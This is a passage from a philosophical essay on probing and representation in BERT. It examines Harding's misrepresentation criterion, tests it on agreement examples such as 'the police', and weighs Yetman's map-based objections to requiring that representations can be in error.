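In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. Suppose a probe gives "waltzes" a 20 percent chance of being a noun and an 80 percent chance of being a verb. The true distribution gives "noun" 100 percent, so the divergence is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. An intervention that raises the probe's probability of "noun" to 70 percent reduces the divergence to 0.51 bits. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. If it doesn't, the mistake may lie in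 another component, and the researcher can repeat the test there.

Unlike an ablation, this test requires the researcher to know the right answer for the input on which the model failed. They can call the labels 0 and 1, but they have to know which one is true of "waltzes", because that determines the direction of the change. They can't get the answer from a record of the model's usual behaviour, since the model's behaviour on this sentence is in question.

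As with probes for truth, whether an activation is in error can depend on the choice of Z. Suppose the model reads "the boys near the car", the activation falls on the singular side of the boundary, and the model writes "greets". The activation is wrong if it represents the number of the subject, but correct if it represents the number of the nearest noun. A researcher can decide between these descriptions by testing more sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. If the activation matches the subject in 95 percent of them, the better explanation is that it represents the subject's number and is occasionally wrong. If it matches the nearest noun almost every time, there is little reason to say that it represents the subject's number and is usually wrong.

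Harding's test has a weakness when two faults cancel. In English, "the police" takes a plural verb. Suppose an activation wrongly marks it as singular, but a later layer has learned to switch the verb's number whenever the subject is "the police". The model then correctly writes "the police are". Correcting the activation would make the model write "the police is". Because that makes the output worse, the activation had not misrepresented anything by Harding's definition. Most people would say that it had, and that the later layer was compensating.

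### The case against requiring error

Yetman's reasons for leaving misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation also concern the gap between accuracy and success. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will navigate well by using it in the normal way, but will reliably fail by holding it the wrong way round and ignoring half of the turns. A map that shows only the highways correctly is mostly inaccurate, but it works perfectly for a driver who stays on them. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing without the procedure that uses them, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention error.

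These examples count against Shea's claim if it means that accuracy alone explains success. Like the police case, they also show that checking whether the output improves is an imperfect test of whether an activation was wrong. But the Misrepresentation criterion requires only that error be possible, and both maps meet it. Yetman calls one accurate and the other mostly inaccurate, which makes sense only if there is a standard for what a map of Toronto should show.

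Harding could answer that a state counts as a representation only relative to a task, so the second map is accurate in every respect that matters for highway driving. Yetman anticipates this reply and objects that it makes representation too narrow. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If each route were a separate task with its own representation, the explanation would lose the generality that made it attractive. The objection is fair for very narrow tasks, but Harding's definition also allows a task as broad as navigating the whole city.

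Yetman's remaining reason is that knowledge is a representational state, yet nobody can know something false. That seems less of a problem for a network's activations. A person's true belief may count as knowledge, but the person could have had the same kind of belief and been wrong. The criterion requires only this possibility, and Harding applies it to parts of a system, not to what a person knows.

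Leaving the criterion out seems to let in a feature that should be excluded. Yetman's four conditions are meant to be sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. An activation seems to meet all four for the feature "produces an activation on the plural side of the boundary". Only the clause about error excluded this feature from the earlier Ramsey sentence about BERT. Yetman could exclude it by requiring behaviour related to something other than the activation itself, such as the grammatical number of the subject, but the researcher would then need the concept of number to say which behaviour is related to it.
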